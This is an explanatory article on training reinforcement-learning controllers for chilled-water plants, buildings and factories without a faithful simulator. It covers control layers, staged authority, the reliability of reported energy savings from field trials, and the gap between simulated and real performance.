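# Learning controllers on live infrastructure without a faithful simulator

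## What does a learning controller control, and why is a faithful simulator usually missing?

A learning controller is software that sets equipment (pumps, boilers, valves, switches) by a decision rule learned from data or trial and error rather than written by hand. The main way to get such a rule is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and keeps the actions that lead to a higher total. Researchers usually run the trials in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage and years of practice can take hours. Buildings, electricity grids and industrial plants rarely have a simulator that matches the real system, so engineers who want a learning controller there must work with an imperfect model, learn from old operating records, or experiment on equipment while people depend on it.

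Learning controllers are attractive mainly because they could save energy. Space cooling alone uses around 10% of the world's electricity, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), and the rules that run most cooling plants are far from optimal.

### One plant, from sensor to valve

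A chilled-water plant, the kind that cools a campus or a shopping centre, has the same layers of control as most infrastructure and is easier to picture than a refinery. Cold water runs through pipes to coils, fans blow indoor air across the coils, and the warmed water returns to the chiller, which removes the heat. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Control sequences for chilled water systems*, the chiller's main parts are an evaporator, where heat passes from the water to a refrigerant, a compressor, which moves the refrigerant, and a condenser, where the refrigerant releases the heat. In a large plant, the heat usually passes into a separate water loop that runs to outdoor cooling towers.

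All of this machinery runs on control loops. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor moves to close the difference. The University of Central Florida's *Standard Chilled Water Tertiary Pump System Controls* (2020) describes a typical loop. The lead pump speeds up when the pressure difference in a building's chilled-water pipes drops below the setpoint and slows when it rises above, though never below 15% of full speed. The chiller has its own loop, which throttles the refrigerant to keep the leaving water at its set temperature.

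Supervisory control is the job of choosing those setpoints. At UCF, one loop adjusts the pressure setpoint of another based on the positions of the valves at the air handlers, in order to lower the pressure. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment that the cycle times of such nested loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

At most sites supervisory control consists of hand-written rules. ASHRAE (2021), the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, published a model set for chilled-water plants as an addendum to its Guideline 36. The plant may start if it has been off for at least 15 minutes, the schedule allows it, the outdoor air is above a lockout temperature (typically 60°F), and at least one coil valve has signalled a need for cooling. The chiller itself starts only once a signal confirms that the pumps are running.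 To decide how many chillers to run, the rules estimate the cooling the building needs:

required cooling (tons) = water flow (gallons per minute) × (return temperature − supply setpoint, in °F) ÷ 24

Water flowing at 1,200 gallons a minute with a temperature difference of ten degrees Fahrenheit carries a cooling load of 500 tons, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. The rules divide the load by the capacity of the chillers already running and add another chiller when the result reaches a threshold. For screw and scroll chillers the threshold is 80%, so a plant with two 200-ton screw chillers starts the second at 160 tons. For variable-speed centrifugal chillers it varies between 45% and 90%, depending on the temperature difference the compressor has to work against.

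The building management system stores these rules, collects the readings and relays the commands. Factories and refineries use distributed control systems or programmable logic controllers for the same purpose. Operators watch the plant on screens, change setpoints, and can take over completely in manual mode.

Interlocks are fixed protections that block or stop equipment under set conditions, whatever any software commands. A points list for campus chillers at Missouri S&T gives hard-wired interlocks and safeties a separate code to distinguish them from ordinary software signals. Most building codes also require an emergency switch outside the chiller room. The equivalent in refineries and chemical plants is a safety system with its own sensors and logic. It is often fully independent of the ordinary controls, so it keeps working if they fail.

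### Where the learning controller attaches

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to use RL in this stack: it can tune an existing local loop, replace that loop, work with a planning controller, or choose the setpoints that the local loops follow. Choosing setpoints is the natural role, because the local loops already do their job well and the interlocks stay in place. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt where the learned commands overwrite only the supervisory rules, and those rules return if the temperature in a storage tank leaves its limits.

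The vocabulary of RL is easiest to learn on a real plant, and the chiller plants on which Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane ran trials will do. The state is the set of readings on which the controller bases its decision: 50 measurements, out of 176 available, every five minutes. The action is a list of twelve settings, among them the water temperature of each chiller (40 to 52°F), the number of cooling towers in use (one to three) and the pressure in the chilled-water pipes. The reward is the energy the plant uses in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. In the textbook version, learning means finding the policy with the highest expected value of

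r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A learning controller adds up future rewards instead of choosing the action with the highest immediate reward because some actions restrict what the plant can do later. Switching off a chiller saves power at once, but the trial plants limited each chiller to switching on and off at most once in two hours, so the remaining machines had to be able to carry the load for that long.

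The limits are constraints of two kinds. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, which software can check before it sends an action. They had another 24 on future readings, such as a requirement that the supply water stay at or below 45°F over the coming minutes. The controller can only predict whether an action will break these, and the prediction can be wrong.

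Exploration means taking actions other than the one currently believed best, to learn their effects. The controller on these plants explored 5% of the time, choosing among settings that looked promising but had uncertain outcomes. Unlike exploration in a simulator, exploration on a running plant affects the building's occupants, who get whatever water temperature results.

### Rules, planning and learning

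The main alternative to both hand-written rules and RL is model-predictive control (MPC). It uses current measurements, a model of the plant, and forecasts of weather and occupancy to compute the best sequence of actions over the next hours or days, applies only the first action, and then plans again from new measurements. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) compares how the three methods compute an action. A hand-written rule uses only measurements, MPC uses measurements, forecasts and a model, and RL uses the state and a policy that already incorporates what was learned about the plant's behaviour.

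Calibrating a model for MPC takes days to weeks of data from the building, while learning an RL policy often takes years of it. MPC needs heavy computation at every decision, whereas RL does its heavy computation beforehand and then decides almost instantly. MPC includes limits directly in its calculation, but it can still break them if its model is inaccurate. Basic RL only subtracts a penalty from the reward when a limit is broken, so violations are to be expected.

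Most projects have trained their RL policies in a simulation of the building, even though RL's selling point is that the basic method needs no model. Nagy and colleagues point out that this takes the same modelling expertise as MPC, a requirement that keeps MPC out of most commercial buildings.

RL may also have little room to improve on existing rules. They cite a simulation of a medium-sized office in which the Guideline 36 rules for air handling matched both optimisation-based and RL controllers on energy use. They call having RL rediscover the experts' reactive rules "a fool's errand" and advise reserving it for problems where planning ahead helps, such as storing heat or cold before electricity prices change.

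### Why nobody has the simulator

A simulator is faithful if a policy's performance in it predicts the policy's performance on the real system. Go has a faithful simulator because the rules of the game are the simulator. Researchers have built many training environments with building-modelling software (commonly EnergyPlus or Modelica), but there is usually no faithful model of the particular plant that somebody wants to control.

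Every plant is different, so even ASHRAE's standard rules leave some values to be measured on site. A simulator needs all of these values and many more. To find the minimum speed of a cooling-tower fan, for example, the guideline suggests that a technician set the fan to 10% speed, check whether the blades are visibly turning, and raise the speed until they are. For a condenser pump, the technician lowers the speed in steps of 2% until the flow falls to its design value, then repeats this for each combination of chillers.

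Luo and colleagues consider physics-based models of building load possible but laborious, and hard to justify in an older building unless it is due for a major refit. Some of the information needed can't be bought at a reasonable price, because manufacturers often do not disclose the logic inside their controllers or the detailed behaviour of their components. A detailed model can also be too slow to learn from, since RL training requires running it many times. Lademann and colleagues explain that such a model has to simulate slow changes in temperature and sudden switching at the same time.

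Checking a model against the plant requires sensors, and plants have few of them. The Darmstadt factory, a research site, has far more instruments than an ordinary factory, but its engineers still cannot tell accurately how much heat a storage tank holds from the three thermometers in it. Sensors also drift. At one of the Google and Trane sites, the chiller thermometers' readings gradually diverged from those of the thermometer in the shared pipe, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller thermometers.

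The plant also changes over time. Scale, dirt and corrosion degrade a chiller over months to years, and a cleaning restores its efficiency in a day. Owners add equipment and switch electricity tariffs. During the Google and Trane trials, engineers made several revisions to the software that passed the controller's commands to the machines. Unlike the load in a data centre, the cooling load in a commercial building also swings as people come and go. A model that was faithful in spring may therefore be inaccurate by autumn without anyone noticing.

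### When a rough model is good enough

A useful simulator only has to be right about how the available options compare. At one trial plant in mild weather, running two chillers used more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons, and less at 800 tons. A model that overstated all power use by a tenth would still choose correctly at every load, because it would overstate both options by the same proportion. But a model that overstated only the two-chiller figure by a tenth would wrongly choose one chiller at loads just above the point where both options use the same power.

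The opposite case is more dangerous because it looks like success. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network on less than a year of records from the hand-written rules. It predicted energy use well, but its predictions did not depend on the controller's actions at all. The old rules had kept many settings nearly constant, so the other readings were enough to explain the energy use. This made the model useless for choosing settings. The engineers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected from experts and past data. They then accepted a larger average error to get a model that responded properly to actions.

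Average error can also mislead because a policy optimised against a model moves toward the settings where the model predicts the best performance. Some of those will be the settings where the model is most wrong. The resulting loss of performance on the real system is the sim-to-real gap.

### Three routes, and how much authority to give

Without a faithful simulator, engineers can train a controller in an inaccurate one and try to limit the harm caused by its errors. They can also use offline learning, which uses only recorded operating data, or live learning, in which the policy updates from data it produces while controlling the real system. Lademann and colleagues tried a simulator and want to investigate offline and live learning next.

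Learning from records is inexpensive and safe, but if the existing controller always does the same thing in the same situation, its records contain no evidence about the alternatives. Many public datasets on building energy do not even include the control actions. Learning on the live plant produces the missing evidence, but only as fast as the plant generates data. One reading every five minutes makes about 300 examples a day, or some 6,000 in three weeks, and the managers of the trial sites expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks. In practice, projects combine these methods, typically by starting with a simulator or records and then continuing live.

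A learned controller may be frozen when engineers install it, or it may keep learning while it runs. Engineers can test a frozen policy at length and then run exactly the policy they tested, though the plant will slowly drift away from the conditions it was trained for. A policy that keeps learning can adapt as the plant changes, but a test from last month was of a different policy. The controller in the Google and Trane trials retrained every day.

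Some hand-written rules also adjust themselves. ASHRAE's logic for cooling without compressors contains a number that may move by 0.02 after a run, depending on how long the run lasted, but always stays between −0.2 and 0.5. An engineer chose the number, the step and the bounds, so anyone can work out the worst case on paper, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network that retrains every night.

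How much authority to give the controller is a separate decision, and operators usually grant it in stages. In shadow mode the controller computes actions that go into a log and no further. In advisory mode it recommends actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out. In closed-loop control its actions reach the equipment without a person approving each one. (Control engineers also say "closed loop" of any circuit with feedback, including the pump and its pressure sensor.)

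Shadow mode is good at exposing absurd commands, broken sensors and contradictory constraints. It cannot show how well the controller would perform, because the plant responds only to the incumbent's actions. Advisory mode gives some evidence of performance, but only for the recommendations that people are willing to follow.

The Google and Trane system effectively began in shadow mode, sending recommendations that had no effect on the plant until an operator flipped a switch. After that, its commands went directly to the plant. If it broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permissible action, the plant automatically reverted to the hand-written rules. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again to return control to the learning system.

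## How much field evidence is there, and how reliable are the reported gains?

Almost all published work on learning controllers for buildings describes simulations. In a 2020 review, Wang and Hong found that about 11% of 77 RL studies, or eight or nine, had been tested in a real building. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) searched far more widely for *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. They found 16 papers from about twenty years that field-tested RL for heating and cooling, and 638 that did not, so about 2.4% included a field test. The lower share probably reflects the wider search more than a decline in field testing. For MPC, they found 90 papers with a field test and 2,148 without, or about 4%.

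### The sixteen papers

Khabbazi and colleagues included only journal articles and refereed conference papers, which they found through Google Scholar, Scopus and publishers' databases. They excluded theses, white papers and technical reports, and dropped a conference paper when a fuller journal version existed. Reporting was so incomplete that they had to contact the original researchers about 45 of the 104 papers they kept. They wrote to 32 people, and 26 answered.

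The final set has 24 papers on homes, covering 52 tests, and 80 on commercial buildings, covering 154. Three of the home papers and 13 of the commercial ones tested RL, and two of those 13 also tested MPC. Of the 206 tests, 45 took place in laboratories, so not all of this is strictly field evidence.

All the RL teams trained their controllers in a simulator first, most often one built around a neural network, so no controller in the collection learned to run a building from scratch by experimenting on it.

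Twelve of the sixteen papers reported a saving in energy or cost:

| Site | Days of testing | Baseline | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, Knoxville | 5 | Simulated | 11–21% of cost |
| Residential module, Dübendorf | 5 | Measured | 27% of energy |
| Three conference rooms, Aachen | 5 | Measured | 34.7% of energy |
| Eight rooms in a test facility, Iowa | 6 | Simulated | 8.3% of cost |
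| One room in a test facility, Berkeley | 7 | Measured | 0.6–39.6% of cost |
| One office, Singapore | 10 | Measured | 14% of energy |
| One conference room, Pittsburgh | 21 | Measured | 16.7% of energy |
| One office, Syracuse (RL and MPC) | 25–27 | Measured | 18–38.6% of energy |
| Three-storey school, Granada (RL and MPC) | 43 | Measured | 33% of energy |
| Single-level office building, Pittsburgh | 78 | Measured | 16.7% of energy |
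| University and mixed-use buildings, US (Google and Trane) | 90 | Measured | 9–13% of energy |
| Three-storey mixed-use building, Nashville | 365 | Measured | 13.1–14.3% of energy |

Only the tests in the last four rows had a measured baseline, ran for more than a month and covered roughly a whole building or plant. Three of those four reported savings between 9% and 17%. Most of the figures above 25% come from tests that covered a few rooms or lasted a few days. Twelve rows are too few to establish that savings are smaller in longer, larger tests, but the same pattern appears in the much larger set of MPC tests, and there are physical reasons for it.

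### Measuring against a controller that is switched off

A saving is the difference between the energy a plant used and the energy it would have used under the incumbent controller. Nobody can meter the second quantity because the plant runs only one controller at a time. Two identical buildings side by side, or one building inside a climate chamber, would solve this problem, but hardly any researchers have either. The rest have to estimate the second quantity, and each method introduces its own bias.

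The simplest way to measure a new controller's gains is to run the old rules, then the new controller, and compare. But the weather and the number of people in the building will have changed between the two periods. For this reason, Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, considered it impossible to establish equivalent test conditions over hours, days or weeks. Engineers can correct for weather by dividing energy use by degree-days, a running total of how far the outdoor temperature was from some comfortable base, but this doesn't correct for other changes. If a tenant moved out or a technician repaired a stuck valve between the two periods, the resulting savings will appear to come from the new controller.

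Google and Trane alternated the controllers from day to day, which spreads slow changes evenly over both. The remaining bias is carryover from one controller to the next. Suppose the learning controller lets a building cool down in the evening and the incumbent takes over at midnight. The incumbent then has to reheat the walls, so the comparison favors the learning controller twice, by lowering its measured energy use and raising the incumbent's.

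A refinement is to pick each day's controller at random. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* describes a test of this method that applied a virtual change in chilled-water temperature to two years of hourly data from 639 buildings. Compared with the conventional before-and-after method, random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74% and typically needed 36 weeks instead of 104. It also came much closer to the true saving when occupancy changed partway through. Control software suits this method better than, say, new windows because an engineer can switch it off for a day.

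A third option is matching, in which the engineer compares only days or hours with similar weather and a similar cooling load, and discards the rest. The discarded days tend to be the extreme ones, so the result may not hold in a heatwave. Matching on load can also hide savings, because the controller can affect the load. If a controller lets rooms run slightly warmer, they need less cooling, and comparing only days of equal load misses that saving.

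The most common formal method is a regression baseline. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe the usual model:

daily energy = base use + a × (degrees below a heating threshold) + b × (degrees above a cooling threshold)

The engineer fits the base use, the two slopes and usually the two thresholds to about a year of data from operation under the old rules. The engineer then uses the weather from the test period to estimate what use would have been under those rules. The saving is that estimate minus the metered use.

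However, the calculated saving also includes the effect of any later change in the building. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) fitted a baseline of this kind to a hotel. The baseline matched total energy use to within 0.07% over one 46-day period, but was off by nearly 8% in a separate 43-day check. The hotel had started using 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak outdoor heat and humidity. An 8% error is about as large as the savings expected from many projects.

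Some researchers measure the building only under the new controller and compare the result with a computer simulation of the building under the old one. The reported savings then depend on a simulator that was not good enough to train on. Khabbazi and colleagues found that tests in commercial buildings reported average energy savings of 23% with simulated baselines and 17% with measured ones. In homes, the figures were 34% and 23%. Too few tests used simulated baselines for a proper statistical comparison, but average savings in both energy and cost were higher with simulated baselines in both kinds of building.

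They suggest two causes. The models' errors are often as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. The models also need tuning by hand, so a researcher under pressure to publish could bias the results without meaning to.

### Savings that the next room pays for

In 110 of the 154 commercial tests, the controller managed only part of a building. Among tests with a measured baseline, energy savings averaged 27% when the controller managed part of the building and 13% when it managed all of it. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

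Heat moving between rooms is the likely explanation. In winter, a controller that lets one room cool down saves energy in that room. Heat then flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating uses more energy to replace it. A researcher who meters only the controlled room will therefore overestimate the saving.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of the error. For one controlled zone beside one ordinary zone, when energy prices change slowly,

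overestimate ÷ true saving = (heat flow per degree to the neighbouring zone) ÷ (heat flow per degree to the outdoors)

In their example, the advanced controller runs a quarter of a small building through a five-day cold snap. The controlled zone exchanges 90 watts per degree with its neighbour and 45 with the outdoors, so the formula predicts that the saving will be overestimated by 200% (90/45). In the simulation, heating the controlled zone cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83 (18%). But heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62 on a bill of $40.66, about 1.5%. For a room with no outside wall, the denominator is zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious.

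The error is smaller when the controller saves money by moving heating to cheaper hours rather than by keeping the room colder. *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026), by the same two researchers, simulated a two-storey house over a whole winter with advanced control on the ground floor only. With a heat pump and prices that varied by time of day, the ground floor appeared to save $103, but the whole house saved $62. With a flat price, the figures were $83 and $29. The simulations used simplified physics, but the heat flow between adjacent spaces is not in doubt. None of the 46 papers on commercial buildings that controlled only part of a building corrected for this heat flow.

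Short tests have a related problem because buildings store heat. When a new controller takes over, the walls and floors are still warm from the old controller's heating. If the new controller lets the temperature drift down, this stored heat keeps the rooms comfortable for a few days with less heating. After the test ends, the old controller has to use extra energy to warm the structure again. The effect is small over a month but may account for most of the measured savings in a three-day test.

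Tests lasted from one day to one year, and 82 of the 198 with a known duration lasted less than a week. Short tests give very noisy results. One project ran MPC in nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida for two to 24 days each, and its energy savings ranged from −29.8% to 91.1%.

### What survives

Khabbazi and colleagues then kept only the tests with a measured baseline, control of a whole building or a large part of one, and at least seven days of operation. That left 53 of the 206 tests, from 30 of the 104 papers. They averaged the results with each test weighted by its length:

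average saving = sum of (saving × days) ÷ sum of days

Homes cut energy use by 22% and costs by 16%. Commercial buildings cut energy use by 15% and costs by 13%. Individual energy savings ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%.

The 15% average pools RL with MPC, and most of the tests are MPC, so it shouldn't be quoted as the savings from learning controllers. The commercial cost figure is based on six tests. The average is also weighted by days, so one year-long trial counts as much as fifty-two week-long trials. This is reasonable if longer trials are better, but it makes the average depend heavily on a few buildings. Only 9% of the original papers reported a confidence interval for their savings.

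### How long a test has to run

Even an unbiased baseline leaves random error, so a short test may be unable to distinguish a real saving from noise. ASHRAE's Guideline 14, its guide to measuring energy savings, has a formula for this, and according to Gondian and Thiery the 2023 edition still recommends it. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017) gives it in this form:

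U = t × 1.26 × (CV ÷ F) × √[(n ÷ n′) × (1 + 2 ÷ n′) ÷ m]

U is the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving, so U = 0.5 means plus or minus half the saving. CV is the typical error of the baseline model, as a share of average energy use. F is the saving as a share of baseline energy. The baseline model uses n days of data, and the new controller runs for m days. The value of t depends on the confidence level the engineer wants, and is about 1 for 68% and about 1.96 for 95%. Two researchers found the constant 1.26 by numerical trials, so that engineers could avoid some matrix algebra.

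The remaining symbol, n′, deals with autocorrelation, the tendency of errors on neighbouring days to resemble each other. A model that underestimates Monday's energy use will probably underestimate Tuesday's too, so the two days carry less information than two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, the effective number of days is

n′ = n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

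Ali and colleagues used a slight variant of the formula to plan a trial at their hotels, where the learning controller has so far run only in shadow mode. Their baseline has 365 days of data, an error of 8.6% and an autocorrelation of 0.70. Suppose the controller really saves 10% and runs for four weeks.

1. The effective number of baseline days is 365 × 0.30 ÷ 1.70, or about 64. A year of data is worth about two months of independent days.
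2. The ratio n ÷ n′ is 5.67, and 1 + 2 ÷ n′ is 1.03. Their product divided by 28 days is 0.209, and the square root of that is 0.457.
3. The factor in front is 1.26 × 0.086 ÷ 0.10, or 1.08.
4. At 68% confidence, U = 1 × 1.08 × 0.457, or about 0.50.

After four weeks, the engineer can say that the saving is between about 5% and 15%, and will be wrong about one time in three. Raising the confidence to 95% raises t from 1 to 1.96. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the test's length, so keeping the same range requires a trial 1.96² = 3.84 times as long, or about fifteen weeks.

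Autocorrelation accounts for most of that wait. With independent errors, about five days would have been enough for the 68% result. Halving the saving to 5% quadruples the time needed to establish it, to about sixteen weeks at 68% confidence and more than a year at 95%.

Only 59 of the 198 tests ran for more than a month. If their baselines were about as good as the hotel's, most of the 198 could not have measured a 10% saving even roughly. Of the RL tests in the table, only the one in Nashville lasted more than fifteen weeks. A well-designed alternating trial can do better than the formula suggests, because it does not depend on last year's data in the same way.

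Experts disagree about whether the formula is too strict or too lenient. SBW Consulting found that it works best for test periods of about six or seven months, and that its correction for autocorrelation may be much too large for daily data. In *Evaluation of Methods to Assess the Uncertainty in Estimated Energy Savings*, Touzani, Granderson and colleagues (2019) tested the standard methods on data from 69 commercial buildings and found that the methods tend to understate the uncertainty. Gondian and Thiery report that in this work the best method's 95% intervals contained the true annual energy use only 71% of the time. They point out that some of the buildings may have undergone unrecorded changes during the test, which would make a sound method look bad. On simulated homes, where nothing could change unnoticed, their own statistical method gave intervals of about the right width.

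Fifteen weeks is therefore a rough planning figure, and it accounts only for scatter in the baseline. If neighbouring rooms are supplying some of the heat, a longer test will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the resulting error.

The guideline's scope, which ASHRAE (2025) revised that October, also excludes major industrial process loads. A refinery that wants to check a supplier's claim therefore has to find its own method.

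### Better than what?

A correctly measured saving can still mislead if the old controller was poor. According to *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), which draws on a workshop of researchers and companies, savings depend as much on the quality of the benchmark as on the quality of the new controller. It recommends re-commissioning the building first, which means checking and correcting the existing controls before installing a new one. Otherwise, the savings attributed to the new controller include those that simpler fixes would have achieved.

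Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a field test of three controllers in its commercial test building: a conventional one, one following ASHRAE's Guideline 36 rules, and one using reinforcement learning (RL). *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) reports that Guideline 36 cut average hourly energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by 45% relative to the conventional controller, while RL cut it by 66%.

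The team then estimated annual savings with a calibrated computer model of the building. Compared with the conventional controller, the published rules in Guideline 36 saved 42% of energy and RL saved 54%. For every 100 units of energy used under the conventional controller, the building would use 58 under Guideline 36 and 46 under RL, so RL would use 21% less than Guideline 36.

The 54% and 21% savings are both accurate for the same controller. A building owner still running conventional rules could get more than three quarters of the modelled saving from a free set of instructions, without any learning. The 21% saving is still substantial, and a better result for RL than the tie in the simulated office that Nagy and colleagues cited.

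The model's 21% figure is uncertain, because the raw field measurements imply a larger advantage of 38% (34 units against 55). The two estimates differ by almost a factor of two on the comparison that matters most, although they are fairly close on what Guideline 36 saves. One test building can't settle which is more accurate. More trials should include a third arm like this one, because a comparison with neglected controls mostly shows how much the neglect was wasting.

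### What never gets published

A review of published papers misses failed trials that were never published. Khabbazi and colleagues acknowledge that impressive results are easier to publish, and their tables contain some hints of selective reporting. Nine of the 104 papers describe a field test but report no field saving, and five of those nine give a simulated saving instead, in one case 31–36%. This can have innocent explanations, and at least one of the nine had no baseline to compare with. The researchers who ran the earliest MPC trial in the collection, in Iowa in 2005, did report that their field savings were negligible, although their simulations had predicted 17–27%.

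Selective publication would also produce the link between short tests and large savings. A three-day test can show a huge saving by luck, and teams are more likely to write up lucky results than unlucky ones. Even after Khabbazi and colleagues removed the least reliable tests, the average energy saving in commercial buildings was 20% unweighted and 15% when longer tests were given more weight. Stored heat and selective publication both tend to inflate the savings reported from short tests, and nobody has separated their effects.

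Vendors' figures deserve even more suspicion. A company that evaluates its own product can choose the site, the baseline and the test period, and then decide whether to release the result. Sellers of predictive control software have advertised cuts of 10–40% in heating and cooling costs. But when Granderson and colleagues tested model predictive control in 2018 at an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school, for 108 to 170 days, energy savings ranged from −0.4% to 8.9%. Both the product and the method differ from most of what this field now calls learning, but the trial is one of the longer ones on record and found some of the smallest gains.

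The business case for a controller also depends on what it costs to install, run and maintain, but only 13 of the 104 papers gave any information on these costs. In those papers, labour was the main cost. One MPC project in an office building took 239 person-days, of which 79 went on developing and integrating the model. Another, in a house, took 190 engineer-days, although the team expected the next house to need only 40.

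Verifying the gains is also expensive. In a small commercial building in New York State, the hardware for an MPC system cost $975, and the team spent another $7,330 on instruments to measure whether it worked. A research project can justify that expense, but an ordinary building owner usually has little reason to spend seven times the price of the controller's hardware to check the gain a vendor reports.

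## What is lost when a policy moves from a simulator to the real system?

Every RL team in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues trained its controller in a simulator before the field test, so each of those tests also showed how a policy copes with the move. Written out, the sim-to-real gap is

gap = average reward in the simulator − average reward on the real system

The two averages should cover the same weather, demand and prices, which is as hard to arrange here as when measuring savings. An owner cares less about the gap between them than about whether the policy beats the existing controller on the real plant, which it can do even if it falls far short of its simulated score.

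### Where the gap comes from

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that includes the control of particle accelerators, attributes the gap to a simulator that was wrong from the start or a real machine that later drifted away from it. Trials in buildings show in more detail how simulators can be wrong.

When a policy performs worse on the real system than in simulation, an obvious possible cause is that the simulator gets the physics wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a detailed EnergyPlus model of a family house in Madrid. The living room has a large glass front facing the garden, and the model did not fully capture how the spring sun would heat the house. Some rooms in the real house kept getting warmer even with their heating valves shut.

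A simulator can also model the physics well but leave out some of the equipment's own control software. *Controlling distributed energy resources via deep reinforcement learning* (Touzani, Prakash and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory test cell fitted out as a small office. In one experiment, electricity was expensive from 4 pm to 9 pm, and the policy chose air temperature and airflow settings that should have left the heating and cooling idle. Instead, the air handler heated the room in August at the peak price. When the team later replayed the same weather and occupancy in the simulator, the policy chose similar settings, but the simulated heating power was close to zero. The team's best explanation is that the model had simplified the air handler's built-in control sequence.

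A policy never receives some of the information it needs. In Darmstadt, two storage tanks with the same thermometer readings may require different decisions, but the policy has to treat them alike. In Madrid, residents left bathroom doors open and steam from their showers spread through the house. This caused trouble because indoor humidity was one of the readings that most influenced the policy's decisions, so the engineers had to add sudden bursts of moisture to their model.

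Sensors and actuators cause more mundane trouble. The Berkeley team found that it had connected some of the wrong sensors and mixed up units. In Madrid, two of the readings used in training did not exist in the real house. The valves there depended on Wi-Fi relays, which installers usually put inside a metal enclosure that weakens the signal. If a relay lost its connection, its valve could stay in the old position until the next decision half an hour later.

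Even a well-built simulator can leave a policy unprepared for conditions that were rare in training. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a different policy at the Berkeley facility. On a hot afternoon, the policy kept the chilled water too warm to cool the room, and a separate safety routine had to lower the water temperature an hour later. The researchers could not establish why the policy did this, but they suspect that training included too few hot days and that the simulator rarely produced cases where the room and the supply air both missed their targets. Training had also been unstable, so the policy may have performed poorly even in the simulator.

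The remaining source is the search for a high simulated score. Suppose a controller has 81 possible combinations of settings that all cost the same in reality, and the simulator's cost estimates contain independent random errors of about 5%. The combination that looks cheapest will, on average, look about 12% cheaper than it is. A thorough search will therefore find an apparent saving that is entirely model error. Choosing among trained policies by their simulated scores has the same effect. Touzani and colleagues trained eight policies for each experiment, differing only in the random numbers used in training, and installed the one with the best simulated score. In two of the three experiments, only four of the eight had converged to a realistic solution.

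### How a 1% error can become a 99% error

A standard result in RL theory, the simulation lemma, puts a ceiling on the gap. Suppose the simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. They differ only in their transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state given the current state and action. Let ε be the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, for whichever state and action it gets most wrong. Then for any policy,

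|value in the simulator − value on the real system| ≤ γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and "value" means the expected discounted sum of rewards.

The argument takes three steps.

1. The highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Landing in the wrong state can therefore cost at most that much.
2. At each step the simulator puts at most ε of the probability in the wrong place, so one step adds an error of at most γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ).
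3. The same error can recur at every later step. Adding up the discounted errors multiplies the total by 1 ÷ (1 − γ) again.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 99, which is almost the whole range of possible values, 0 to 100. The lemma therefore allows a policy to score 1 on the real system after scoring 100 in a simulator that assigns 99% of the probability correctly. These numbers are ordinary for the field. With a decision every five minutes, a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, or about eight hours.

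The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because a plant can lose all its future reward only once. A more careful calculation lowers the bound to about 50, and a plant can lose that much. For example, if the simulator omits a fault that has a 1% chance at each step of shutting the plant down permanently, a policy that earns the full reward until the fault occurs is worth 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

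Most plants recover more easily than that. If an office gets half a degree too warm, opening a valve cools it again. Suppose the effects of any wrong step disappear within twelve steps, or one hour. A wrong step can then add at most 12 to the loss instead of 100, and the ceiling drops from 99 to about 12. A rough model is therefore safer for a system that recovers quickly than for one with a large tank, a battery or a machine that must run for hours once started.

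The lemma is hard to apply to real models for two reasons. First, it counts all wrong predictions equally, so a model that always predicts 22.1°C when the room reaches 22.0°C has the worst possible ε, although the error is harmless. Other versions of the lemma measure how far off the prediction is, but they need assumptions about how smoothly the plant behaves. Second, ε is the error for the worst combination of state and action, whereas engineers usually report an average over recorded operation, which is a poor guide to the error at the settings a new policy will prefer.

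When the upper bound on the loss is large, the actual loss may still be small, but a small model error can't by itself guarantee that the policy will work. Somebody has to test it on the real system.

### Darmstadt: ahead in simulation, behind in the factory

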